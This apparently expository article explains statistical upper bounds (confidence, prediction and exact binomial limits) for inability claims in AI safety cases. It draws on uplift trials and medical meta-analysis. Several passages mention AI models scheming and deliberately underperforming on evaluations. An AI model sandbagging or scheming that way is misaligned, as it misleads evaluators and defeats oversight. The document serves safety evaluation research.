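# Conservative prediction bounds for claiming an AI model falls below a harm threshold

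## The inability claim, the cheap score and the few expensive studies

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model lacks the capability to cause a stated harm, even without safeguards. Developers and outside evaluators make such claims when they decide whether a new model can be released without special protections. Often they have only a cheap score for the new model, meaning its result on an inexpensive proxy test such as a benchmark. For a few earlier models they may also have an expensive outcome, the result of a costly study closer to real harm, such as a randomised trial with human participants. They can fit a line to the earlier models' scores and outcomes, then use it to predict the new model's expensive outcome from its cheap score. The prediction may be too low, so a cautious evaluator sets an upper bound above it and checks whether the bound is below the harm threshold, the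 value of the expensive outcome at or above which the risk counts as unacceptable. There are several such bounds, and they differ in width because they bound different things, so a claim can hold under one and fail under another.

### Inability claims in safety cases

Inability claims mostly appear in safety cases, which the nuclear power and aviation industries used long before the AI industry did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument.

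In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments an AI developer can make into four types. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it with every restriction removed. A control argument relies on monitoring and other barriers around the system. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will behave as intended even though it could do great harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that developers have shown to be credible. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments highly for practicality and potential strength but poorly for how well they carry over to more powerful systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities.

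The inability claim can fail for one harm and still hold for another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an unreleased Amazon model on the planning of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The tests measured uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than with public tools alone. By the paper's criteria, the model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain.

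*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. Its top-level objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state this in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably. Under this objective they place risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They say developers should examine the easiest risk models first, because a system too weak for those is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

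Each risk model then leads to proxy tasks, which here are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, the solver needs hacking skill to retrieve a hidden string from a target system. One set tests finding vulnerabilities and the other tests exploiting them. Finally, in the evaluation, the AI system attempts the tasks alone, under human supervision or together with a human user. The developer compares the result with that of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice", on the same tasks. If the system cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the risk model is of no concern.

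Part of the difficulty is measurement. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can show a system has a capability by letting it succeed, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators prompted it badly or that it was underperforming on purpose. They therefore want developers to train the system on the proxy tasks before counting a failure as evidence. The cheap score is assumed below to reflect the model's best effort, which is generous.

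### From a failed proxy to a missing capability

Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks that evaluators can feasibly run and on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. The correlation has exceptions, so a model that fails even a perfectly measured proxy may still have the capability. They propose to support the prediction that a failing model lacks the capability with expert opinion and with experiments on how real people of each skill level perform. They concede that the lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability case less credible.

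Reviewers criticised a Google DeepMind safety case for the same gap. The case claimed that a model was incapable of scheming, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals the model's developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objected that the evaluations observed behaviour in specific tasks, whereas the claim was that the model lacked a capability.

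The gap can be wide in biology. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 76 participants with only the internet, 5 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 4 of the 77 who also had leading AI models, which the researchers had chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based tasks. A benchmark may therefore closely track the outcome of one expensive study and hardly track that of another, so an evaluator has to establish the relation for the outcome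 that matters.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose fitting a regression across older models to predict uplift from benchmark scores, then applying it to each new version. They would reserve human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast crosses a threshold set in advance. The regression replaces a yes-or-no judgement about whether the proxy is adequate with a measured slope and error. Their rule compares the forecast itself with the threshold. They also ask that forecasting tools quantify uncertainty, but do not specify which kind of bound a developer should use.

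### Why anchors are few

An anchor is an earlier model that has both the cheap score and the expensive outcome. Each anchor needs its own study, which takes a lot of work. The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable participants, and specialists then graded every attack plan at least four times. Published prices are hard to find, but one figure comes from a neighbouring field. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) had to abandon a fully planned neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost 300,000 US dollars, after losing a major grant.

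Testing for some harms requires human participants. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes this point about manipulation, where a realistic test needs a person for the model to try to manipulate.

Researchers also can't simply rerun an old trial when a new model appears. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, one of whom noted that testing a second model would mean recruiting a second group of participants. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and three were not expected to be published. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory and concluded that such experiments are not viable for every release. They recommend running a few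 large studies and using them to build cheap benchmarks for later systems, which would still leave researchers with few anchors.

Vaccaro and colleagues list only nine public evaluations of harmful uplift. Four of them report no uplift ratio, and none compares more than three models on the same task. Even a large trial may be hard to pair with a cheap score. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could switch freely among models from three companies, and two new models were added during the final weeks, so no single model's score corresponds to the trial's one outcome. A bound on a study's outcome also covers only the route to harm that the study's designers chose. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others.

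### A line through six anchors

Suppose an evaluator nevertheless has six clean anchors. The numbers in the table are invented and serve as the worked example from here on. The outcome could be, for example, the percentage of novices who finish a laboratory task with the model's help. The harm threshold is 36, and the new model has a cheap score of 50.

| Invented anchor | Cheap score (x) | Expensive outcome (y) | Value on the fitted line | Residual |
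|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| C | 40 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| E | 60 | 26 | 30 | −4 |
| F | 70 | 41 | 36 | +5 |

A straight line has a slope, the rise in outcome for each extra point of cheap score, and an intercept, its height at a score of zero. An anchor's residual is its actual outcome minus the value on the line. The method of least squares picks the slope and intercept that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The solution is

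slope = Sxy / Sxx, intercept = mean y − slope × mean x.

Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the cheap scores from their mean. Sxy is the sum, over the anchors, of each score's distance from the mean score times the outcome's distance from the mean outcome. Here the mean score is 45, the mean outcome is 21, Sxx is 1,750 and Sxy is 1,050. The slope is 1,050 / 1,750 = 0.6 and the intercept is 21 − 0.6 × 45 = −6, so the fitted line is y = 0.6x − 6. The line describes only the range where the anchors lie, so the outcome of −6 at a score of zero has no meaning. For the new model, which scored 50, the line gives an outcome of 24.

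The spread of the outcomes around the line is the residual scatter, usually measured by the residual standard deviation, s. The squared residuals add up to 66, and s is the square root of this sum after dividing it by the degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of anchors minus the number of quantities the fit had to estimate, here 6 − 2 = 4, so s = √(66/4) = 4.06. The subtraction corrects for measuring scatter on the same anchors used to fit the line. With only two anchors, the line would pass through both exactly, leaving no residuals and no information about scatter. Each extra benchmark uses up another degree of freedom, so a formula with five benchmark scores and an intercept would fit all six anchors perfectly and leave zero degrees of freedom.

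Four is small enough that s can fall well below the true scatter. If the errors are normally distributed, s will be less than half the true scatter in about one of every eleven sets of six anchors, and it would be impossible to tell from those anchors alone.

The position of the line is uncertain too, and more so in some places than in others. The fitted line always passes through the point of averages, here (45, 21). Write σ for the true scatter, which s estimates, and n for the number of anchors. The height of the line at the average score then has a variance (a squared standard error) of σ²/n. The slope has a variance of σ²/Sxx, and an error in the slope tilts the line around the point of averages, so that its effect grows with the distance from there. The two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add. At a new score x0, the variance of the line's height is σ² times

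h = 1/n + (x0 − mean x)² / Sxx.

At the average score of 45, h is 1/6, or 0.167. At 50 it is only slightly higher, at 0.167 + 25/1,750 = 0.181. It rises to 0.524 at 70, on the edge of the anchors, and to 1.32 at 90, well outside them. The invented model has a low h because its score is close to the middle of the anchors. A model that outscores all its predecessors is at a disadvantage, and h measures the part that comes from its distance from the middle, provided the line stays straight beyond the anchors.

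### Showing that the outcome lies below a limit

The prediction of 24 is 12 points below the threshold, almost three times s. Only an underestimate could hurt anyone. If the study would have come out at 40, a dangerous model has passed as harmless, whereas a result of 15 would mean only that the evaluator was more cautious than necessary. An inability claim therefore needs a one-sided upper limit, which is a value meant to lie above the quantity of interest with a stated probability, with no lower limit.

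A two-sided 95% interval normally leaves 2.5% of the error probability beyond each end, so its upper end is a one-sided 97.5% limit. A one-sided 95% limit leaves the whole 5% above it. With normal errors and 4 degrees of freedom, the one-sided 95% limit is 2.13 standard errors above the estimate, compared with 2.78 for the upper end of the two-sided interval. With a very large number of anchors, the 2.13 would fall to 1.64. It is higher here because the scatter has to be estimated from so few residuals.

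A more consequential choice is which side has to produce the evidence. Medical researchers face this choice when they want to show that a new drug is not appreciably worse than the established one. A finding of "no significant difference" does not show this, because a small or careless trial will find no significant difference between almost any two drugs. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers fix in advance the largest loss of benefit they would accept, called the margin, and presume that the new drug is worse by at least that much. They give up the presumption only if a one-sided upper limit on the loss is below the margin. An inability claim can follow the same logic, with the harm threshold as the margin and a presumption that the model is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues also have the reviewer of a safety case start from that presumption. Noisy data then raise the limit and weaken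 the claim, whereas under the ordinary test they help the developer.

In the wet-lab trial, for example, the main comparison was far from significant (P = 0.759). But few participants in either group succeeded, and Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result could not support an inability claim if the harm threshold were a doubling of the success rate. It could support one if the threshold were a tripling, at least for the average novice and the models of mid-2025. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

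The rule that Gupta and colleagues used for Amazon's model puts the burden of proof on showing uplift, as an ordinary significance test does. They count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and amounts to at least 10% of the scale, both for plans that people wrote with the model from the start and for plans they revised with it. This guards well against false alarms. When the biological domain does not meet the rule, the study has failed to detect material uplift there, and an upper limit on the uplift would take a separate calculation. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks. They want researchers to follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. An inability claim needs only the half of that test that checks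 the upper limit.

### What the 95% refers to

The percentage attached to a limit describes the procedure that produced it. Suppose the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with six new anchors of the same kind, new studies, a new line and a new limit. If the assumptions hold, a 95% limit will lie above its target in at least 95% of these repetitions. The actual success rate is the limit's coverage. Any single limit either lies above its target or does not, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the six anchors, so the figure is not a 95% probability that this model is safe. Hong and colleagues report limits from a Bayesian analysis, which instead are probability statements about the effect itself and depend on prior assumptions. Neither kind of limit accounts for a true relation that is curved where the analyst assumed it was straight, unless the analyst builds that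 possibility in.

Before choosing a formula, the evaluator has to define the "target" that the upper limit applies to. For the invented model, it might be the average outcome of all models that score 50, the outcome of this one model, or a level that 95 out of every 100 models with that score stay below. All three choices use the same six anchors and the same line, but the resulting limits do not all fall on the same side of 36.

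## The case for a confidence limit on the average relation

A confidence limit is an upper limit for the average outcome of models with a given cheap score. In Lizotte and Tahmasebi (2018), *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, a confidence interval is a range that contains a fixed feature of the underlying distribution with at least the stated probability. For the invented model, the feature is the height of the true line at a score of 50, and only the upper end of the range matters. The formula is

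confidence limit = prediction + t × s × √h.

The prediction is 24, the residual standard deviation s is 4.06 and h is 0.181. The standard error of the line's height is therefore 4.06 × √0.181 = 1.73. For a one-sided 95% limit with 4 degrees of freedom, t is 2.132, so the limit is 24 + 2.132 × 1.73 = 27.7, more than 8 points below the harm threshold of 36. A 99% limit would be 30.5, which is also below the threshold.

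Adding anchors moves the limit towards the line. If the evaluator had ten models at each of the six scores instead of one, with the same line and scatter, h would be a tenth as large, t would fall to 1.67 and the limit would be 24.9. With a hundred models at each score, the limit would be 24.3. More anchors make the estimate of the line more precise, but they do not reduce the scatter of individual models around it. If that scatter consists of real differences between models, about 41% of models that score 50 would have outcomes above the limit of 24.9, and the share would approach half as more anchors were added.

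*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025), a paper for medical researchers, warns that readers sometimes mistake a confidence interval for a measure of how much effects vary.

 

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrate the mistake with two sets of medical studies. One contains eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results agree closely. The other contains 80 artificial studies with widely differing results. Both sets give the same average and the same confidence interval, because the second set's larger number of studies exactly offsets its greater spread.

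### When the scatter is only study noise

The objection that many models lie above the limit assumes that the scatter reflects real differences between models. The scatter could also come from the studies. Anchor F's outcome is 5 points above the line, perhaps because model F helps novices more than its cheap score indicates, or because its study recruited unusually capable novices by chance. A model's true outcome is the result its study would give with unlimited participants. If all the residuals are sampling error, the six true outcomes lie on the line, and so does the new model's. Only the height of the line is then uncertain, so the confidence limit on the line is also a limit on the new model's true outcome.

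The prediction limit of 33.4 also allows for the scatter of one further study. But an evaluator bases an inability claim on a score from an inexpensive test because nobody will run that study. Its sampling error has no effect on how much harm the model could help someone cause, so it should not be added to the limit. Higgins and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. They think it is usually more relevant to predict the true effect in a new setting than the estimate a new study would report, because the range for the estimate depends on the study's size. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could raise or lower a model's prediction limit by imagining a smaller or larger trial.

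This argument works only if the harm threshold applies to the true outcome. If a developer's policy required safeguards whenever a study reported 36 or more, the study's noise would matter. The confidence limit also suits a claim about an average, such as a regulator's estimate of the typical outcome across many models with the same score. An inability claim is usually about one model, so using the limit to support it requires assuming that models with the same score have the same true outcome.

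### Splitting the scatter

An evaluator does not have to choose between treating all the scatter as noise and treating it all as real. Each study's standard error shows how much sampling error to expect in its result. Suppose that it is 3 points for every anchor, which corresponds to a variance of 9. The residual variance is s² = 16.5, so

16.5 = 9 (study noise) + 7.5 (real differences between models).

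The real differences then have a standard deviation of √7.5, or 2.7 points. A limit for the new model's true outcome has to allow for these differences and for the uncertain height of the line, whose variance is 16.5 × 0.181 = 2.99. It can leave out the noise of a further study. Higgins and colleagues propose an interval of this kind for medical studies, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* spells out its formula: the average plus or minus t times the square root of the variance between studies plus the squared standard error of the average. Applied to the line, with only the upper end kept, it gives

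24 + 2.132 × √(7.5 + 2.99) = 30.9.

This figure is approximate because it treats the study noise as known and uses the t multiplier as an ad hoc allowance for estimating the real differences from few studies. Higgins and colleagues also subtract one more degree of freedom than they would for directly observed effects. Doing the same here would leave 3 degrees of freedom and raise the limit to 31.6.

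An interval for the average and an interval for a new study can lead to different conclusions. Higgins and colleagues apply their method to 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks, compared with healthy people. The 95% interval for the average deficit runs from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, so the average is clearly above zero. The interval for the true deficit in a new study runs from −0.01 to 0.74, which includes zero.

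The result also depends heavily on the size of the anchor studies. If 21% of participants succeed, a standard error of 3 points requires about 184 participants using the model. With 77, the standard error would be 4.6 points and the noise variance about 21.5, more than the entire residual variance of 16.5. The estimated variance of the real differences would then be negative, which is usually rounded up to zero, and the limit would fall from 30.9 back to 27.7. An evaluator with less precise studies would therefore get a more favourable limit from the same six outcomes.

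### Whether six anchors can show that models do not differ

The residual variance of 16.5 is itself an estimate. If the errors are normal, dividing the sum of squared residuals by the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-square distribution gives a 95% interval for the true variance. With 4 degrees of freedom those points are 11.14 and 0.484, so the interval runs from 66/11.14 = 5.9 to 66/0.484 = 136. The lower end is below the assumed noise variance of 9, so noise alone could account for the residuals. At the upper end, real differences between models would have a variance of 136 − 9 = 127, or a standard deviation of 11.3 points. About one in seven models that score 50 would then have a true outcome above 36, even if the fitted line were exactly right.

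Real collections of studies can be just as uninformative. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* includes an example with five small trials of a treatment for bone pain. The estimated variance between the trials is 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 20.6.

A significance test does not settle whether the scatter is all noise either. The usual test divides the sum of squared residuals by the noise variance, which gives 66/9 = 7.3. Noise alone would produce a value at least that large about 12% of the time, so the test finds no significant differences between the models. But if the real differences had the estimated variance of 7.5, the test would detect them in only about 27% of sets of six anchors. An evaluator who takes this result as proof that the scatter is noise makes the same error as a developer who treats "no significant uplift" as proof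 of safety.

There is also little reason to expect the differences to be zero. Higgins and colleagues accept that flawless studies of the same physical constant share one true value, but say this assumption is rarely defensible in the biomedical and social sciences. Two AI models with equal benchmark scores may differ in how clearly they explain a procedure or how often they mislead a beginner. *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data*, a study of medical meta-analyses, warns that an estimate of zero should cause concern when there are few studies, because real differences probably exist but have not been detected. It suggests assuming moderate or large differences and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

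The invented model does fairly well on this check. If the evaluator assumes that the real differences have a standard deviation of 5 points and treats that figure as known, the limit is 33.2. The limit exceeds 36 only if the assumed standard deviation is above 6.6 points, almost two and a half times the estimate. The evaluator can't rule out a figure that high from the six anchors alone, so they would need other evidence against it. The most direct evidence would be repeated studies of the same model, because any disagreement between them must come from the studies themselves.

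### The Active Site trial as an anchor

Repeating a study is expensive. The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues cost 1.9 million US dollars and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher helped run it. Most of the cost is fixed, and METR expects that adding another model for participants already recruited would be straightforward. The trial is an imperfect anchor because participants used several models, but it shows how uncertain even a large study's outcome can be.

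Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial. The novices received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers, which is appropriate for testing an inability claim. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the participants with AI models and 12% of those with the internet alone would complete all three, but only 4 of 77 with AI models and 5 of 76 with the internet alone did.

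The table gives the main outcome and the results for each task. The percentages are rounded, and a ratio above 1 favours the group with AI models.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting (preparatory) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
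| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement (additional) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture difference was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding with AI and 40 of 64 without it.

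"No significant uplift" therefore describes all six rows, but their intervals exclude very different amounts of uplift. For pipetting, the interval excludes an increase of more than about a quarter. For RNA measurement, it does not exclude a quadrupling. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the trial found no significant improvement in novices' ability to complete the tasks, but modest gains in intermediate progress. This summary is accurate, but it omits the upper limit needed to support a claim of inability.

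For the core tasks, the upper end of the interval is 2.62 as a ratio and 6.9 percentage points as a difference. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find. This trial excludes an effect that large for the average novice using those models, and it also excludes a fivefold uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

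Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model after the trial, which pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. For the core tasks, it gave a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. This estimate is above 1, while the raw ratio is below 1, because the model also uses results from the other tasks, where the AI group mostly did better. For a typical task of this kind that was not in the trial, the ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the raw core result has the same upper end by coincidence. The pooled analysis uses more of the data, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another.

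The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. A small improvement at each step can matter later, when a better model helps more people complete the last step.

### Exact limits for small counts

The trial's outcome can also be the success rate of the people who used AI, as in the worked example. That rate is 4/77, or 5.2%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper limit of 9.4%, but this method assumes a roughly normal distribution, which is a poor approximation with only four successes.

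The exact method uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes when participants succeed independently with the same probability p. The upper limit is the value of p at which four or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time:

sum over k = 0 to 4 of C(77, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(77 − k) = 0.05.

Here C(77, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 77. The solution, 11.5%, is the exact limit. If the harm threshold were a success rate of 10%, the normal approximation would support the inability claim, but the exact limit would not. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. With two more successes, the exact limit would be 14.8%.

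The calculation is simpler when nobody succeeds. The probability of no successes among n participants is (1 − p)^n, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n shortcut comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If none of the 77 participants had succeeded, the upper limit would have been 3.8%. With ten participants and no successes, it would be 26%, while the shortcut, which is less accurate for such small groups, gives 30%. An evaluator who wants to show a success rate below 1% needs at least 299 participants and no successes. The ordinary standard error is zero when no one succeeds, so an evaluator who used it to split the scatter would treat such a study as free of noise.

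Adding participants reduces sampling error but does not correct an error that all the studies share. METR suggests that trials like Active Site's may underestimate a model's real-world capabilities, because participants can be slow to learn how to use the model and outside developers may need months to build tools around it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more did better at cell culture. If practised users would succeed 50% more often than the novices in the anchor studies, the invented model's predicted outcome would be 36 instead of 24. The confidence limit would still be 27.7, and further studies of the same kind would only bring it closer to 24.

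## The case for a prediction limit on the next model

A prediction limit is an upper limit on the outcome of one new model with a given proxy score. The confidence limit of 27.7 allows only for the possibility that six anchors put the line at the wrong height. The prediction limit also allows for the new model's distance from the line.

### Adding the new model's own error

Call the height of the true line at a score of 50 μ. The fitted line misses μ by an error with a variance of σ² × h, where σ is the true scatter and h is 0.181. If someone ran the expensive study on the new model, its outcome would also miss μ, by an error with a variance of σ². The two errors are independent because the new model played no part in fitting the line. Their variances therefore add, and the gap between the new outcome and the prediction has a variance of

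σ² × h + σ² = σ² × (1 + h).

The evaluator does not know σ and has to use the estimate s. With normal errors, the gap divided by s × √(1 + h) follows a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, so it is below 2.132 in 95% of cases. Rearranging gives

prediction limit = prediction + t × s × √(1 + h).

For the invented model, the prediction limit is 24 + 2.132 × 4.06 × √1.181 = 33.4. The harm threshold is 36, so the inability claim holds at the 95% level and at any level up to about 97.3%. At 99%, t rises to 3.747 and the prediction limit to 40.5, so the claim fails, even though the 99% confidence limit was only 30.5.

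The new model's own error, the 1 in the formula, accounts for about 85% of the variance behind the prediction limit. Adding anchors reduces h and brings t down towards 1.645, but doesn't change the 1. The table shows both limits as the number of anchors grows, with the same line and scatter and the anchors spread evenly over the same six scores.

| Number of anchors | 95% confidence limit | 95% prediction limit |
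|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| 60 | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| 600 | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| Unlimited | 24.0 | 30.7 |

With unlimited anchors, the prediction limit would still be 24 + 1.645 × 4.06 = 30.7, because the new model's own error remains. Only less noisy studies or a proxy score that tracks the outcome more closely would lower it further.

### Why the model's own departure belongs in the limit

A developer who makes an inability claim wants to release one particular model. That model may be unusually helpful to novices even if other models with the same score are harmless on average. Anchor F's outcome was 5 points above the line. A new model that far above the line would have an outcome of 29, which exceeds the confidence limit of 27.7.

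The confidence limit lies 2.132 × s × √h above the prediction, while the new outcome varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of σ × √(1 + h). Under the normal model, the new outcome would therefore fall below the confidence limit in only about 77% of repetitions. A developer who used that limit for a single model would think the risk of error was 5% when it was about 23%.

Subtracting an assumed study-noise variance of 9 gave a limit of 30.9 for the new model's true outcome, 2.5 points below the full prediction limit. This reduction is uncertain because the evaluator has only four degrees of freedom for estimating how much the models really differ.

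Suppose the noise variance is 9 and the real differences have a variance of 7.5, as estimated. In about 30% of sets of six anchors, the residual variance would still come out below 9, and the evaluator would put the real differences at zero. In those sets, the limit would be above the new model's true outcome only 74% of the time. Over all sets, the coverage is about 90% instead of the intended 95%. The more cautious version of the calculation, which gave 31.6, raises it to only 91%. The full prediction limit covers the true outcome about 98% of the time, so it misses the 95% target by less, and on the cautious side.

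Partlett and Riley (2017), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, found a similar weakness when they simulated medical meta-analyses to test the usual 95% prediction interval for the true effect in a new study. The interval was reliable only when the studies were of similar size and real differences between them accounted for more than about 30% of the variation in results. When those differences were small and the studies varied in size, coverage was far too low, and adding studies did not consistently correct it. In the worked example, real differences make up 45% of the residual variance, but exceeding 30% does not guarantee full coverage with only six anchors.

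An evaluator with good evidence about study noise could still prefer the lower limit. Otherwise, 33.4 is the better default because it does not require splitting the scatter.

### What the 95% guarantees

For a prediction limit, each repetition of the exercise includes fresh outcomes for both the anchors and the new model. If the assumptions hold, the new model's outcome will be below the limit in exactly 95% of these repetitions. Lizotte and Tahmasebi stress that the 95% probability refers to the old data and the new observation jointly, and that people often misunderstand this.

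In their example, one procedure produces intervals that always contain 95% of future observations. Another produces intervals that contain all of them half the time and 90% of them the other half. Both procedures give valid 95% prediction intervals, but a user of the second cannot tell which kind of interval they have. The argument for a tolerance limit starts from this problem.

The guarantee also covers only one further observation. If a developer uses the same six anchors to clear five models that all score 50, each limit has a 5% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one fails is higher. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% equally among the models and using a 99% limit for each. That limit is 40.5, so none of the five models passes.

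The 95% figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the errors are normally distributed. Lizotte and Tahmasebi note that a prediction interval of this kind depends on normality at any sample size. Averaging over many anchors brings the error in the line's height closer to normal, which helps a confidence limit, but a prediction limit also depends on the error of a single new model, which is not averaged.

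The second assumption is that the spread is the same at every score and for every model. If the new model came from a group with twice the spread of the anchors, the nominal 95% limit would cover its outcome only about 84% of the time. Six residuals are too few to reliably detect such a difference.

A common shortcut sets the limit too low even when both assumptions hold. The analyst adds 1.645 times the residual standard deviation to the prediction, as though the line and the scatter were known. In the worked example this gives 30.7, which would be right with unlimited anchors but has about 90% coverage with six. Most of the lost coverage comes from using 1.645 instead of 2.132.

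Ghasemi Hamed and Ebadi Kivaj (2016), in *Reliable Prediction Intervals for Local Linear Regression*, tested a two-sided version of this shortcut on simulated data, using a method that fits a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They fitted each curve to 1,000 points and checked its intervals on 500 others. Only 20 of the 4,000 sets of intervals reached their stated coverage of 90% or 95%. The correction for sample size would be tiny with 1,000 points, so leaving it out can't explain such a large shortfall. They also list as a drawback that the shortcut treats the fitted curve as unbiased. The proper formula for a straight line makes the same assumption, and t and h do not correct for a line of the wrong shape.

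### Predicting clinical benefit in AIDS trials

Medical researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Trials of HIV drugs took years to show whether a treatment prevented AIDS or death, but its effect on the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, was visible within months. Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, used 15 completed trials to estimate how well a treatment's effect on the cell count predicted its effect on AIDS or death.

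The trials provided 24 comparisons between treatments. For each, Daniels and Hughes took the difference in the average change in CD4 count after six months, and the hazard ratio for AIDS or death over two years. A hazard ratio below 1 means that the new treatment did better. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the hazard ratio and allowed the true effects to scatter around it. Their prediction for a new treatment had a variance of

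τ² + β² × δ²,

plus the uncertainty of the line itself. Here τ² is the variance of the true effects around the line, β is the slope and δ is the standard error of the new treatment's CD4 difference. They left out the noise of a future clinical trial because they wanted to predict the true benefit.

The formula for the invented model omits the term β² × δ² because that model's predictor score counts as exact. Suppose instead that the new model's score has a standard error of 3 points, while the anchors' scores are exact. With a slope of 0.6, the extra variance is 0.36 × 9 = 3.24, and the prediction limit rises from 33.4 to about 34.2. If the anchors' scores are equally noisy, the residual scatter already includes much of this error, so adding the term would count that part twice.

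The intervals were wide enough to change the conclusion. For a treatment that raised the CD4 count by 20 cells per cubic millimetre more than the comparison treatment, with a standard error of 10, the predicted hazard ratio was 0.84. Its 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 1.07, so it did not exclude harm. At 40 cells, the prediction was 0.71 and the interval ran from 0.53 to 0.92. Daniels and Hughes concluded that a difference of about 30 to 40 cells was needed to be reasonably certain of any benefit. Few of the treatments in the 15 trials had achieved a difference that large. Later statisticians called the smallest sufficient difference the surrogate threshold effect.

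Daniels and Hughes found some evidence that the true effects did not scatter around the line at all. By their measure, the data supported this more than three times as well as the alternative, which they described as positive but not strong evidence. They still allowed for scatter in their predictions, and even with 24 comparisons, the amount of scatter depended on their assumptions. For an exactly known difference of 20 cells, one starting assumption about the scatter gave an interval that ended at a hazard ratio of 0.97, which excluded harm, but another gave an interval that ended at 1.05, which did not.

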